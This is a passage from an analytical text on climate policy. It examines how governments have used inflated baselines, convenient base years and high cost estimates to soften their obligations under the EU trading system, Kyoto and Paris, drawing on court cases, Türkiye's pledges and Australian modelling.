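In September 2009, the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decision on Poland. It accepted that the Commission could build its own model and compare national plans with the results. But the Commission had to examine the government's data and explain why they failed the directive's criteria, and could not simply replace them with its own figures. It also had no power to set a binding maximum, because the directive left the choice of cap to each state, and the principle of equal treatment could not change that.

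The court found that the example of Britain and the other three countries counted against the Commission. If their plans passed because they were below the Commission's number, its review had started from that number and not from the criteria. The Commission and Britain also warned that the market might collapse if the court annulled the decision. The court answered that even a real danger of collapse would not entitle the Commission to exceed its powers.

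On the same day, the Court of First Instance annulled the decision on Estonia too, in *Republic of Estonia v. Commission of the European Communities* (2009). Mondaq's *EU Court Annuls Commission's Decision on Poland and Estonia NAPs* notes that the price of allowances fell after the rulings. Traders presumably feared that the two countries would now issue the allowances they had originally wanted.

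The Commission appealed in the Polish case and lost again. In *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission could treat states equally by examining every plan with the same care. If it doubted a government's data, it could ask for clarification or prove that the data did not meet the criteria. Even if the Commission's approach would have made the market work better, only the EU's legislators could give it the power to set caps.

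The judgments make an outside reviewer's job difficult. The Commission had to find fault with a forecast years before anyone could know the outcome, whereas the simple theory of inspections assumes that a check reveals the truth. Having a good model of its own was not enough. Still, the Commission could have built a better case. It knew that Poland's request was 40% above verified emissions, and it could have asked which industries would produce the extra 80 Mt and why. Neither court ruled on whether Poland's figures were too high.

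### The Commission loses, but its cap survives

Poland had asked the court to suspend the European Commission's decision during the case, but the court's president refused in November 2007. The 2009 ruling did not give Poland its extra allowances either. The Commission announced that the original plans did not count as accepted, and that neither country could issue more allowances until the Commission had made a new decision.

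The European Commission rejected both plans a second time on 11 December 2009. It said the main reason was that the totals were too high. To comply with the court's ruling, it did not say what total it would accept from Poland. On 9 April 2010, Poland filed a new plan with a cap of 208.5 million allowances a year, the figure the Commission had chosen in 2007. The Commission raised no objection. According to EUbusiness, the only change concerned technical rules for allowances that Poland had kept in reserve.

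The final judgment, in March 2012, therefore had no effect on Poland's cap. The Commission had no right to set the cap itself, but it could keep rejecting plans, and Poland needed an approved plan to give its companies some certainty. Poland's position had also weakened by April 2010. Its plants had emitted less than 208.5 Mt in both 2008 and 2009, which made a forecast of 284.6 Mt impossible to defend.

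### Germany's plan to take surplus allowances back

Germany proposed to deal with bad forecasts differently, by correcting them once the facts were known. In its first plan, in 2004, it gave plants that had opened in 2003 or 2004 allowances based partly on how much their owners expected to produce. The government would reduce a plant's next annual batch in proportion if it produced less than expected, and give it extra allowances from the reserve if it produced more. Similar rules applied to plants that opened later. The Court of First Instance's *Federal Republic of Germany v Commission of the European Communities* (2007) sets out these rules.

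Suppose a cement company expects to produce 1 million tonnes a year and receives 0.8 allowances per tonne, or 800,000 in all. It then produces only 700,000 tonnes and emits 560,000 tonnes of CO2. Without a correction, it has 240,000 spare allowances, worth €4.8 million at €20 each. Under the German rule, its allocation falls to 560,000 and it gains nothing from the high forecast. If it has also reduced its emissions to 0.7 tonnes per tonne of cement, it emits only 490,000 tonnes and keeps 70,000 spare allowances as a reward for cleaner production.

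The Commission rejected these corrections in 2004 and again in its review of the second plans. Its concern for plants that had invested in cleaner equipment was a weak objection to the German rules, because they adjusted allowances for changes in output, not emissions. But the Commission also regarded producing less and selling the spare allowances as a legitimate way to reduce emissions, and a company has less reason to cut output if it loses allowances by doing so.

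Under a separate rule for older plants, Germany would take back allowances only if a plant's emissions fell below 60% of their past average, and it would then reduce the allocation in line with the drop in the plant's capacity use. A plant that used to emit 100,000 tonnes a year and receives 100,000 allowances can sell 39,000 of them if its output and emissions both fall to 61% of their old level. If both fall to 59%, it loses 41,000 allowances and has none to sell. A company close to the threshold could therefore profit by running its plant a little more than it needed to.

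The court sided with Germany in November 2007 and annulled the Commission's ban. It again put the burden of proof on the Commission, because the directive did not prescribe how states should allocate allowances. The ruling came less than two months before the first period ended, when the allowances were almost worthless.

### One cap for the whole EU

EU governments and the European Parliament had agreed to abolish national caps before the court ruled on Poland and Estonia. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2008 proposal, the reason was that national caps could not sufficiently guarantee the EU's planned cuts. A single EU-wide cap replaced them in 2013. Governments also began to auction a large share of allowances, and industry received free ones based on common benchmarks, which set the same number of allowances per tonne of a product in every country. A government could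 no longer get more allowances for its companies by predicting higher national emissions.

The EU-wide cap for 2013 was 1.927 billion allowances. The Commission calculated it by averaging the annual totals under the national plans for 2008–2012 and reducing the result by 1.74% a year, as EUbusiness reports. The reduction starts from the middle of that period, according to the European Parliament. Because the cap was based on the national plans, it would have been about 72 million allowances higher in 2013 if Poland had received all it asked for in the earlier dispute, and later caps would also have been higher.

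Even so, a surplus built up during the second period and carried over into the third. The Commission had started from accurate emissions figures, but it still had to predict economic growth, and its forecasts dated from before the financial crisis. It expected the British economy to grow by 14.3% between 2005 and 2010. If growth came to only 3%, the formula would set the cap about 11% too high, an error about twice the size of the 5% cut the Commission had obtained. For Latvia, with expected growth of 50%, a few bad years could cause a much larger error.

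Companies could also cover their emissions with credits from emission-cutting projects abroad. The Commission let every country's companies use these credits for at least 10% of the cap. If plants had emitted 100 Mt in 2005 and the cap was 95 Mt, they could hand in another 9.5 Mt of credits and legally emit 104.5 Mt, more than in 2005 despite the 5% cut in allowances.

The average price of an allowance fell from €22.2 in 2008 to €7.3 in 2012, according to Krawiec. It did not fall to zero as in 2007 because companies could keep spare allowances for later years, but this also preserved the surplus. The new EU-wide cap did not remove that surplus, and its starting point still included the growth the Commission had expected before the crisis.

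## Base years and projected baselines in Kyoto and Paris pledges

No one can reject a Kyoto target or a Paris pledge the way the European Commission could reject an allocation plan. Kyoto targets were measured against past emissions, which reviewers could check, so a government gained more from a favourable base year than from a false figure. Under the Paris Agreement, many governments set both the target and the projection it is measured against.

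### Kyoto's convenient base years

In 1997, Russia and Ukraine agreed to keep their emissions in 2008–2012 at or below the 1990 level, but their emissions had already fallen steeply after the Soviet economy collapsed. If a country's emissions had dropped by a third by 1997, they could grow by 3.2% every year until 2010 without exceeding the target. The target left room for emissions to recover completely, which forecasters at the time did not expect. La Hoz Theuer, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *International transfers under Article 6 in the context of diverse ambition*, cite projections from 1998 that already put these countries' business-as-usual (BAU) emissions below their targets.

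Some countries used base years earlier than 1990, such as Poland (1988) and Hungary (the average of 1985–1987). Poland's limit was 94% of its 1988 emissions. That was still far above what the country was emitting by 2003, and it did not require anyone to falsify an inventory.

The total surplus for 2008–2012 was more than ten billion tonnes, about five years of emissions from all the plants in the EU trading system combined. Russia and Ukraine held most of it. Most of the surplus was never sold. According to La Hoz Theuer and colleagues, countries with slack targets sold about 450 million Kyoto units directly and issued about 840 million more as joint implementation credits.

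Kyoto's rule against overselling hardly limited sales of hot air. A country had to hold back units equal to 90% of its assigned amount or five times its latest annual emissions, whichever was lower. Suppose a country may emit 500 Mt over the five years and actually emits 50 Mt a year. It has to keep 250 Mt, the lower of 450 and 250, so it can sell the other 250 Mt, which is its entire surplus.

Some buyers were uneasy about paying for nothing, so sellers offered to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions through "green investment schemes". No international rules governed these schemes, and for some sales nobody made sure that the money was invested. If the proceeds from ten units pay for a cut of five tonnes, five of the units are still hot air. La Hoz Theuer and colleagues think the average sale paid for cuts of far less than one tonne per unit.

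Whether this was gaming is debatable, because the other governments knew about the surplus when they signed. Some researchers regard it as part of the bargain, since the eastern countries would have something to sell and the United States could buy it to meet its own target. One of these researchers argues that without the surplus, governments might have agreed on looser targets, perhaps allowing more additional emissions than the surplus did. The United States then stayed out and Canada withdrew, which left the surplus units without those buyers. If both had taken part, the countries with Kyoto targets would have needed the whole surplus and further cuts to meet them.

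### Land clearing in Australia's base year

Kyoto generally left forests and land use out of the base year. Under Article 3.7, however, countries where land-use change and forestry had been a net source of emissions in 1990 had to include their emissions from land-use change that year. The clause mattered mainly to Australia, where farmers had cleared far more land in 1990 than they were clearing by the time of the negotiations. Land clearing made up roughly a quarter of Australia's base-year emissions. Australia, which had also used economic modelling to argue that cuts would be unusually costly for it, got a target of 108% of its base-year emissions.

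A country in roughly this position might have had 1990 emissions of 30 units from land clearing and 100 from everything else. Its limit would be 108% of 130, or about 140. If clearing then fell to 10 for reasons unrelated to climate policy, all its other emissions could rise by 30%. If the rules had counted later clearing but left the 1990 clearing out of the base year, the limit would have been 108, and the other emissions would have had to fall by 2%. The advantage came from including a source that was already shrinking, and an auditor would have had nothing to correct because the emissions from clearing were real.

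### The Doha rule

At a 2012 conference in Doha, governments extended Kyoto to 2013–2020 and adopted a rule to limit new hot air. Article 3.7ter caps a country's new assigned amount at eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010 and cancels any excess. If a country's target would let it emit 80 units a year, or 640 over eight years, but it emitted only 50 a year in 2008–2010, its ceiling is 400 and it loses the other 240.

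The rule doesn't need a forecast, so no government can gain from a high one. It is still only a rough substitute for BAU emissions. This country has to cut 5 a year if its BAU emissions rise to 55, and still has 5 a year of hot air if they fall to 45. The reference years also included the financial crisis, so a country with unusually low emissions in 2009 got a stricter ceiling.

Article 3.7ter did not affect the units left over from 2008–2012, which Kyoto's original rules let countries carry forward without limit. Russia, which held the largest surplus, took on no target for the second period. The Doha amendment entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

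### Outside estimates of the first Paris pledges

Many developing countries set their first Paris targets, in 2015, as cuts from a business-as-usual (BAU) projection. Climate College's *Facts4COP21*, by researchers in Melbourne, compares each of these projections with one based on the latest emissions data and growth rates from the IPCC's fifth assessment report. It finds that Indonesia's baseline might be inflated by as much as 889 Mt, Türkiye's by 752 Mt, and Paraguay's by as much as 300%.

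These gaps are large enough to cancel most pledges. A baseline inflated by 300% is four times the true figure, so a pledge against it requires no real reduction unless the promised cut exceeds 75%. Indonesia's official BAU for 2030 was about 2,880 Mt, and an overestimate of 889 Mt would cancel its unconditional 29% pledge. Türkiye had pledged 21%, but an overestimate of 752 Mt would cancel any pledge up to 64%.

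A gap between two projections cannot establish intent, and the Melbourne benchmark also had errors. It was 752 Mt below Türkiye's official business-as-usual projection of 1,175 Mt for 2030, which implies emissions of 423 Mt. Türkiye's annual emissions had already reached 483 Mt by 2023, after subtracting what its forests absorbed. The benchmark was therefore too low, although the official projection looks wrong by much more.

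La Hoz Theuer and colleagues made a broader estimate in 2017, counting hot air wherever a target lay above BAU emissions under existing policies, whether or not the government had used a BAU baseline. Their main finding was that hot air was about as large as all the cuts pledged by countries with stricter targets. Their estimates varied widely, because they used two sets of projections. Climate Action Tracker had used information about each country, while Meinshausen and Alexander had derived national figures from regional IPCC scenarios. For each set, La Hoz Theuer and colleagues calculated a favourable case, with the strictest reading of each target and the highest BAU, and an unfavourable case, with the loosest reading and the lowest BAU.

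| Projections used | Hot air in 2030 (billion tonnes) | As a share of pledged cuts | Countries with hot air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country information, 28 countries | 0.4 to 5.4 | 8% to 288% | 2 to 6 |
| Regional scenarios, 28 countries | 1.0 to 1.3 | 12% to 30% | 3 to 7 |
| Regional scenarios, 131 countries | 2.1 to 3.3 | 20% to 60% | 47 to 68 |

The highest figure depends mostly on China, which accounts for 3.6 of the 5.4 billion tonnes. Without China, hot air in that case falls to 93% of the pledged cuts, close to the headline claim of "about as large". In every other case in the table, it is at most 60%. The headline claim is nearer to the top of the range than to the middle, but even at the lower estimates for all 131 countries, hot air would cancel a fifth of the pledged cuts.

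Russia, whose pledge used 1990 as the base year, is the only large emitter with hot air in 2030 in all four calculations for the 28 countries. Mexico and South Korea promised cuts from their own BAU projections, yet their targets are at least 13% below BAU in every calculation. Evidently, a projected baseline can lead to hot air but doesn't always, and a base year can still produce plenty of it. La Hoz Theuer and colleagues found no particular characteristic that the countries with hot air shared.

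### One model for 173 countries

If every government uses its own model, an unusually high projection may just reflect an unusual method. In a 2024 article, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, in *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions*, avoided this problem by applying one method to 173 countries, which produced 99% of global emissions in 2018 if land use is left out. For each of five sectors, such as energy and transport, they start from an identity:

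emissions = emissions per unit of GDP × GDP per person × population

The model takes population and income from a standard "middle of the road" scenario that climate researchers use for every country, not from any government's growth forecast. It then estimates how fast emissions per unit of GDP will change, using each country's own history and the experience of other countries, which counts for more where the national data are less informative.

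The identity also shows how much a growth forecast can change a baseline. Suppose that population grows by 1% a year, GDP per person grows by 3%, and emissions per unit of GDP fall by 2.5%. Emissions then rise by 19% over twelve years. If a ministry assumes that GDP per person will grow by 5% a year instead, its projected emissions rise by 49%. The baseline is then 26% higher, slightly more than the 25% needed to cancel a pledge to cut emissions to 20% below it.

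The official business-as-usual emissions projections of Indonesia, Iran and Türkiye for 2030 were more than 50% above the median projection from Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma's model. The researchers conclude that all three countries might do better than their unconditional pledges without much change in policy or technology. They also compare their results with Mexico's projection and trace most of the difference to the energy sector.

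The comparison is limited because its emissions data end in 2018 and its uncertainty ranges leave out uncertainty about growth. Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma therefore call the ranges a lower bound. Even so, faster growth alone could hardly explain a gap of 50%, because GDP per person would have to grow about 3.5 percentage points faster than in the scenario every year from 2018 to 2030.

The model also leaves out land use, which Türkiye's official projection includes. Turkish forests absorb more than they emit, which lowers the official figure, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show a larger gap. Indonesia's forests and peatlands are a large source of emissions, so the same mismatch could exaggerate the gap there.

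A more serious limitation is that the article presents only a few selected countries. Even if every BAU projection were honest, some would be 50% too high, and a researcher looking for examples would find them. Testing for bias would require comparing every official BAU projection with the model and counting how many were too low.

### Türkiye's three targets

Türkiye has filed three targets since 2015, all measured against its own business-as-usual (BAU) projections. The first is in Climate Action Tracker's *Pledges and targets* (2020). Figures are in millions of tonnes and include land use, except in the last column. The break-even ratio is how far the official BAU must exceed true BAU before the pledge stops requiring cuts.

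| Pledge | Official BAU | Announced cut | Limit | Break-even ratio | Room above projected emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed 2015, for 2030 | 1,175 | 21% | 929 | 1.27 | 372 to 412 |
| Filed 2023, for 2030 | 1,175 | 41% | 695 | 1.69 | 122 to 162 |
| Filed 2025, for 2035 | 1,109 | 42% | 643 | 1.72 | 53 to 143 |

The last column shows the room under each limit, which is Climate Action Tracker's estimate of the limit without land use minus its projection of emissions under current policies. The room has shrunk with every pledge, so Türkiye has tightened its targets, but on these projections none of them requires a new policy. In September 2026, Climate Action Tracker's *Policies and action* raised the projection for 2030 from 534–611 Mt to 587–627 Mt, mainly because emissions in 2024 had been higher than expected. If the projection for 2035 rose by the same amounts, the room under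 the latest target would shrink to 37–90 Mt.

The 2023 pledge looks more demanding under Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma's model. If the official BAU of 1,175 Mt is 50% too high, the true figure is about 783 Mt. The 2023 limit, excluding land use, is 749 Mt, so the pledge would require a cut of about 34 Mt. The 2015 pledge would still have required no cut.

Türkiye's latest business-as-usual (BAU) projection, which replaced one based on 2012 data, starts from emissions of 459 Mt in 2018 and reaches 1,109 Mt in 2035. Emissions would have to grow by 5.3% a year to get there. In Türkiye's own inventory, they grew by 1.0% a year between 2018 and 2023, and by 2023 they were below their 2021 peak of 526 Mt, according to the Center for Global Sustainability. Growth at 5.3% would have taken them to about 595 Mt in 2023, 112 Mt more than Türkiye emitted. The government had the 2023 figure when it filed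 the pledge, and emissions would have to grow by 7.2% a year from that level to reach the BAU projection for 2035.

Population growth explains little of this. The government expects the population to grow from 85.4 million in 2023 to 98.6 million in 2050, or about 0.5% a year. Nearly all of the increase in emissions would have to come from economic growth, with cleaner energy offsetting little of it.

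The government's best defence is that its BAU may leave out climate policies already in force. Turkish emissions might have reached 595 Mt in 2023 without the measures Türkiye has taken since 2018. For example, it has paid generous guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, and wind and solar power have grown quickly. But the guaranteed prices date from 2011, so their effects were already visible in the 2018 data.

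Türkiye has not published figures that would settle the question. In the UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – Türkiye* (2026), Japan asked why the country had not estimated how much its policies reduce emissions. Türkiye answered that many policies overlap, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each without counting some cuts twice. This is a reasonable answer, but outsiders still cannot check whether past policies could account for a 112 Mt gap. The pledge names only the modelling framework behind the BAU, and the report with the assumptions is due by the end of 2026.

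### Honest reasons for a high baseline

Fast-growing economies are hard to forecast, and forecasters with no stake in Türkiye's target got its emissions badly wrong too. The percentages that La Hoz Theuer and colleagues calculated imply that in 2015 Climate Action Tracker expected Turkish BAU emissions of roughly 930 to 1,155 Mt in 2030. The upper end is close to the government's own 1,175 Mt, and the whole range is 1.5 to 2 times what Climate Action Tracker expects now. Some of the difference reflects policies adopted since then. Climate Action Tracker may also have relied partly on official Turkish projections, in which case its estimate was not fully independent.

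The regional scenarios put Türkiye's first target 82% above business as usual (BAU), while Climate Action Tracker's figures put it 7% to 20% below. In 2015, a careful outsider could have concluded that the pledge was either demanding or empty, depending on the data set. This evidence is not enough to call the government's first projection a lie.

Türkiye may also lack the skills to make good long-term projections. The country and its UN reviewers identified such projections as a high-priority need for training and support, and a project running from 2025 to 2028 is meant to help. Poor modelling explains large errors, but not why an official baseline should be too high instead of too low.

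A high business-as-usual (BAU) projection might reflect a real development plan. When Türkiye filed its first pledge, it aimed to quadruple its coal-fired power capacity, according to CAN Europe's *Turkey’s woefully inefficient INDC*. The environmental network criticised the pledge for letting emissions rise by 110% from 2012. But if the government seriously intended to build the coal plants, a high BAU projection honestly reflected its plans.

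This defence weakened over time. Investors lost interest in coal, local opposition grew, and Türkiye shelved much of the planned capacity. Yet when it revised its pledge in 2023, with eight more years of data, it kept the 2015 BAU. Climate Action Tracker notes that this BAU assumed much faster growth in emissions than occurred. Keeping a baseline after emissions have fallen short of it is more suspicious than getting it wrong in the first place, although a ministry might also do so to keep its old and new targets comparable. The government still plans to use coal. From 2026 to 2029, the state guarantees most domestic coal plants a price above their costs, and coal-fired generation could reach a new record.

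Türkiye also argues that a developing country with a growing population should not have to meet the same kind of target as a rich one. That may justify allowing emissions to rise, but it does not justify any particular baseline. The government could have expressed the same limit as a rise in emissions of no more than a third from 2023 to 2035.

### What a high baseline can gain

The Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing a target, so a country could promise a large cut and do nothing. Governments still have a reason to make their targets easier, because they care about how their pledges look, both when they announce them and when they report on them later. A 42% cut sounds much better than an increase of a third, and a country that beats its target can present itself as reliable. President Erdoğan announced Türkiye's 2035 target at a climate summit in New York in September 2025, a little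 over a year before Türkiye hosted the annual UN climate conference, COP31, in Antalya.

Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026) describes Türkiye's BAU as unrealistically high and says that, as host, the country should strengthen its targets. Inflation may still impress voters or foreign leaders who, unlike specialists, never compare the baseline with actual emissions, but nobody has measured how large this effect is.

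A very loose first pledge also makes later pledges easier, because a country that is supposed to raise its ambition each time can tighten its target repeatedly without doing much. In 2023, Türkiye almost doubled its announced cut for 2030, and the new target was still loose. The government would have had less to offer that year if its first pledge had been honest.

The gain is easier to price when a country can sell credits. Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets one country count emission cuts made in another. The seller must add the credits it sells to its own reported emissions, so that the two countries don't both claim the same cut. Suppose a country's target is 112, its BAU emissions are 100, and it sells 12 credits without cutting anything. It reports 112 and meets its target, while the buyer can emit 12 more. Global emissions are 12 higher than if both countries had met their targets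 without trading. If the seller's target had been 90, it would have had to cut its emissions to 78 to sell the same 12 credits.

Michaelowa, Hermwille and colleagues, in *Additionality revisited*, point out that the harm is the same whether a government overestimates its business-as-usual emissions "intentionally or not". They propose that an independent body first check a seller's target. If the target contained hot air, each project or policy would have to prove that its cuts would not have happened anyway. But they doubt that sovereign governments would accept an outside benchmark for how ambitious their pledges should be.

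A simpler safeguard is to limit sales by past emissions, much as the Doha rule did. Under a proposal from Brazil, a country could sell credits only for the amount by which its emissions fell below their recent average. La Hoz Theuer and colleagues found that this would block nearly all the hot air in the first Paris pledges. It would also block credits from many real cuts. A growing country that would have emitted 130 units but holds its emissions to 110 has avoided 20, yet it could not sell any credits if its recent average was 100. A flat cap of 1% on each country's transfers would stop about 90% of the hot air, but it would restrict honest sellers as much as sellers of hot air.

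Türkiye has reserved the right to use Article 6 but has not said whether it would buy or sell credits, so credit sales cannot be assumed to be the reason for its high BAU. If it sold its whole surplus for 2035, other countries could emit another 53 to 143 Mt that year, by the estimates above.

Finance is an even less likely motive for Türkiye. The UN climate convention classes it as industrialised, so it cannot get money from the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for developing countries, although it calls international finance essential to its target. Many poorer countries have a stronger financial incentive. They often make one pledge to carry out with their own money and a larger one that depends on foreign support. A high BAU makes the second pledge look like a bigger cut, and donors may pay for reductions that would have happened anyway.

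### Targets without a projected baseline

Some countries have stopped measuring their targets from BAU. Indonesia's pledge for 2035 uses its 2019 emissions as the reference, and Mexico has set a limit in tonnes. Outsiders can compare these targets with actual emissions without examining a projection. But a government still chooses the limit with some forecast in mind, and a limit in tonnes can contain as much hot air as a cut from BAU. Türkiye's limit of 643 Mt would be just as easy to meet if its pledge omitted the BAU projection of 1,109 Mt.

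Governments could require every country to explain how it arrived at its target and any baseline behind it. They have been negotiating guidance on the features of national pledges, but COP31 ended on 22 November 2026 without agreement on it (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). The conference also failed to adopt its main political text, the "pact" described in Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), after a dispute over whether to mention the move away from fossil fuels. Under the conference's draft rules, the guidance on pledges automatically goes on the next session's agenda.

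## Claims about the cost of cutting emissions

Governments have used cost claims to ask for lighter targets, to justify leaving a treaty and to request money. These claims are harder to check than baselines because the cost of a climate policy cannot be measured directly. Estimates for a whole economy come from large computer models, and Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) warn in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that such models may be untestable.

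### How assumptions change an estimate

Suppose a country would emit 100 Mt and must cut this to 80 Mt. The first tonne costs nothing to cut, and each further million tonnes raises the marginal cost by $5, so the last tonne costs $100. The total cost is $1,000 million.

If companies can now buy credits abroad at $40 a tonne, they cut 8 Mt at home for $160 million and buy the other 12 Mt for $480 million, which lowers the total to $640 million. If better technology also halves the cost of each cut at home, they cut 16 Mt there and buy only 4 Mt, and the total falls to $480 million.

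The cost also depends on how the government uses the revenue. A carbon tax of $40 on the remaining 84 Mt raises $3,360 million, or $3,200 million after paying for the credits. If the government returns this money in equal lump sums, the cost stays the same. If it cuts payroll taxes instead, and each dollar of tax cut makes the economy 10 cents better off, the cost falls by $320 million. At 15 cents per dollar, the cost disappears. Such gains may be optimistic, because a carbon tax raises prices, which discourages work in much the same way as a payroll tax.

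| Assumptions | Estimated cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| No trading, current technology, lump-sum payments | 1,000 |
| The same, with credits at $40 | 640 |
| Credits and better technology | 480 |
| Credits, better technology and lower payroll taxes | 160 |
| First row, but with BAU emissions of 110 Mt | 2,250 |

The last row shows that a high BAU projection also raises the cost estimate when the target is a fixed number of tonnes. If the projection is 10% too high, the estimated cost more than doubles, because the country appears to need another 10 Mt of cuts and those are the most expensive. The highest figure in the table is 14 times the lowest, and an economist could honestly defend either.

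*The Costs of Climate Protection*, a World Resources Institute study by Repetto and Austin, compared 162 projections from 16 leading models and found that a few assumptions largely determine the predicted cost of cutting emissions. According to Hamilton and Quiggin (1997), in *Economic Analysis of Greenhouse Policy*, seven assumptions, together with the type of model and the size of the cut, explained 80% of the differences between the projections. Under the most favourable assumptions, the models predicted that cutting emissions would make the economy larger.

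### Australia's case for a lighter target

Before the Kyoto conference of December 1997, the EU proposed that industrialised countries cut their emissions to 15% below 1990 levels by 2010. Australia's prime minister said he would sign an agreement only if it let the country's emissions rise. In a submission published in the UNFCCC's *Information Submitted by Parties on Possible Criteria for Differentiation* (1997), Australia argued that fair targets should impose similar economic costs per person on each country. Under this rule, a country that claims higher costs gets a lighter target, as in the simple model of exaggeration.

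The submission itself relied mostly on figures that other governments could check. Fossil fuels made up 16.8% of Australia's exports, compared with 1.8% for the United States. The World Bank expected Australia's population to grow by 30% between 1990 and 2020, but it actually grew by about 50%. Australia also chose which figures to emphasise. The country, which emitted 27 tonnes per person in 1995, warned that simple comparisons of emissions per person could mislead.

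The government made more dramatic claims at home. It said that uniform targets would cost each Australian $9,000 in savings, leave wages about a fifth lower in 2020 than they would otherwise be, and cost each Australian 22 times as much as each European. These figures came from MEGABARE, a model built by the Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics (ABARE), a government research agency. Hamilton and Quiggin criticised the model in a report for a state agency that promoted sustainable energy and so had a reason to prefer low estimates.

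An earlier claim of $1,900 per person shows how the government arrived at such large sums. ABARE's model put annual national spending 0.27% below business as usual in 2000 and 0.49% below it in 2020. ABARE got the $1,900 by adding up the shortfalls over 25 years, giving later years less weight. The resources minister also quoted the total for a family of four, $7,600, which was about 0.4% of the roughly $1.86 million that family would spend over the same period. The arithmetic was sound, but many people probably compared $7,600 with a single year's income.

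ABARE later revised the model, and the estimated loss rose almost fivefold, to $9,000 per person, or 3.3% of national spending in 2020. Hamilton and Quiggin attribute the rise mainly to a new limit in the model on how far Australia could switch to hydroelectricity. If the economy grows by 3.5% a year, a 3.3% loss delays its growth by about eleven months.

Most of the assumptions that Hamilton and Quiggin criticise raised the cost estimate. In the model, companies had already made every energy saving that would pay for itself, a carbon tax did not speed up innovation, and the government returned the revenue in lump sums. Gas also supplied a smaller share of electricity under a climate policy than without one, although experts expected power companies to switch from coal to gas. The model left out the 40% of Australia's emissions that did not come from burning fuel, where some of the cheapest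 cuts were available. According to The Australia Institute, the think tank Hamilton ran, ABARE itself later estimated that Australia could reduce land clearing for less than $2 per tonne of CO2.

About 40% of the estimated cost came from other countries buying less Australian coal. Australia would have lost those sales whatever its own target was. This loss might justify some compensation, but a lighter target could not prevent it.

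The Australia Institute reported that a US government study put Australia's loss at 0.5% of GDP in 2010, a third of ABARE's 1.5%, and western Europe's at 0.7%. The two models' results also differed on whether Australia would lose more than Europe.

### Who paid for the model

ABARE had sold seats on the model's steering committee. In 1997, the Australian Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, asked to join without paying the $50,000 annual fee. ABARE called the group's expertise valuable but refused to waive the fee. The group then complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies.

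Industry had paid $160,000 towards the original model, about a quarter of its cost, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Report of the investigation into ABARE's External Funding of Climate Change* (1998). It paid $450,000 towards the successor model in 1996–97, or 45% of that year's budget. Nine of the ten sponsors that year came from industry, including Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and the mining company BHP. The tenth was the environment department. The government had required ABARE to raise 40% of its budget from outside sources.

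The Ombudsman concluded that ABARE had failed to protect itself from allegations of undue influence and that the fee kept out groups with little money. ABARE's main report on the model also did not mention the industry funding. The report named an economics professor as an outside referee, although he said his centre had done only a three-day editorial assessment for $3,000.

ABARE replied that its sponsors had differing interests, that it had published the model's assumptions and that other modellers had examined its results. The Ombudsman did not test the model and said she was not questioning ABARE's integrity. Her report is good evidence that companies with a stake in high estimates had access to the modellers, but it does not establish that the companies changed any number. Outsiders could not easily check whether they had, because ABARE had not finished the model's technical documentation.

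### Australia's target and later estimates

A witness before a committee of the Parliament of Australia (2000) called Australia's Kyoto limit of 108% "a major achievement" that recognised the country's economic circumstances. The witness said the limit was still 30% below business as usual, much like other developed countries' targets.

Later ABARE modelling found that meeting the Kyoto targets would cost very little. According to The Australia Institute, the economy would reach the size expected on 1 January 2010 on 19 January instead. That delay implies a loss of less than 0.2% of GDP. This result is not entirely comparable with ABARE's 1997 estimates, because the final target was much easier than the ones ABARE had modelled then. But a minister still said in 2001 that Kyoto would cost more than a severe recession, and his colleagues often quoted a consultancy's estimate ten times as high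 as ABARE's.

Australia stayed within its limit for 2008–2012, although its national carbon price began only in July 2012. It did so in large part because land clearing fell. Nobody can tell from this outcome what a 15% cut would have cost, so nobody can say exactly how wrong the 1997 estimates were.

### American estimates of the same treaty

The Clinton administration had the opposite incentive. It had agreed at Kyoto to cut US emissions to 7% below 1990 levels and needed the Senate's consent. In March 1998, Janet Yellen, the president's chief economic adviser, told Congress that the cost could be as low as $7 billion to $12 billion a year, about 0.1% of GDP, if countries could trade emission permits efficiently.

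That October, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, published a cost range of $13 billion to $397 billion for 2010, or 0.1% to 4.2% of GDP. The Heritage Foundation's *The Department of Energy's Report On the Impact of Kyoto* presented the study as refuting the administration's claim. The Alliance to Save Energy, an energy-efficiency group, rejected the 4.2% figure in *EIA Report Steering Policy Makers Wrong* (1998) because it thought the EIA had ignored cheap energy savings.

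The two official estimates assumed different rules. In the case that gives 4.2%, the United States makes the whole cut by reducing its own energy emissions, without buying any permits abroad. The Energy Information Administration's *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol* sets several models side by side, with and without trading among industrialised countries. The figures are carbon prices for 2010, in 1996 dollars per ton of carbon. (A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of CO2.)

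| Model | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| EIA | 348 | 129 to 163 |
| Charles River Associates | 295 | 109 |
| Electric Power Research Institute | 280 | 114 |
| MIT | 266 | 175 |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | 221 | 100 |

The EIA could not model trading directly, so its second figure comes from cases with easier domestic targets. The trading column also allows for forests and other offsets.

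Yellen's testimony used the Pacific Northwest model, the last in the table, which gives a price of $221 without trading and $100 with it. The administration quoted only $14 to $23 because it assumed much wider trading that included developing countries. Within this one model, the choice of trading rules changed the price about tenfold, much more than switching models did.

Industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, helped pay for two of the studies that the EIA compared. Without trading, Charles River Associates' carbon price was $295 and the consultancy WEFA's was $265. Both are below the EIA's own $348 and close to the figures from MIT and the electricity companies' research institute. If industry money influenced these studies, it did not make their carbon prices unusually high. However, WEFA published only the case without trading because it did not believe that governments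 would agree on trading rules by 2020, although they agreed on them in 2001.

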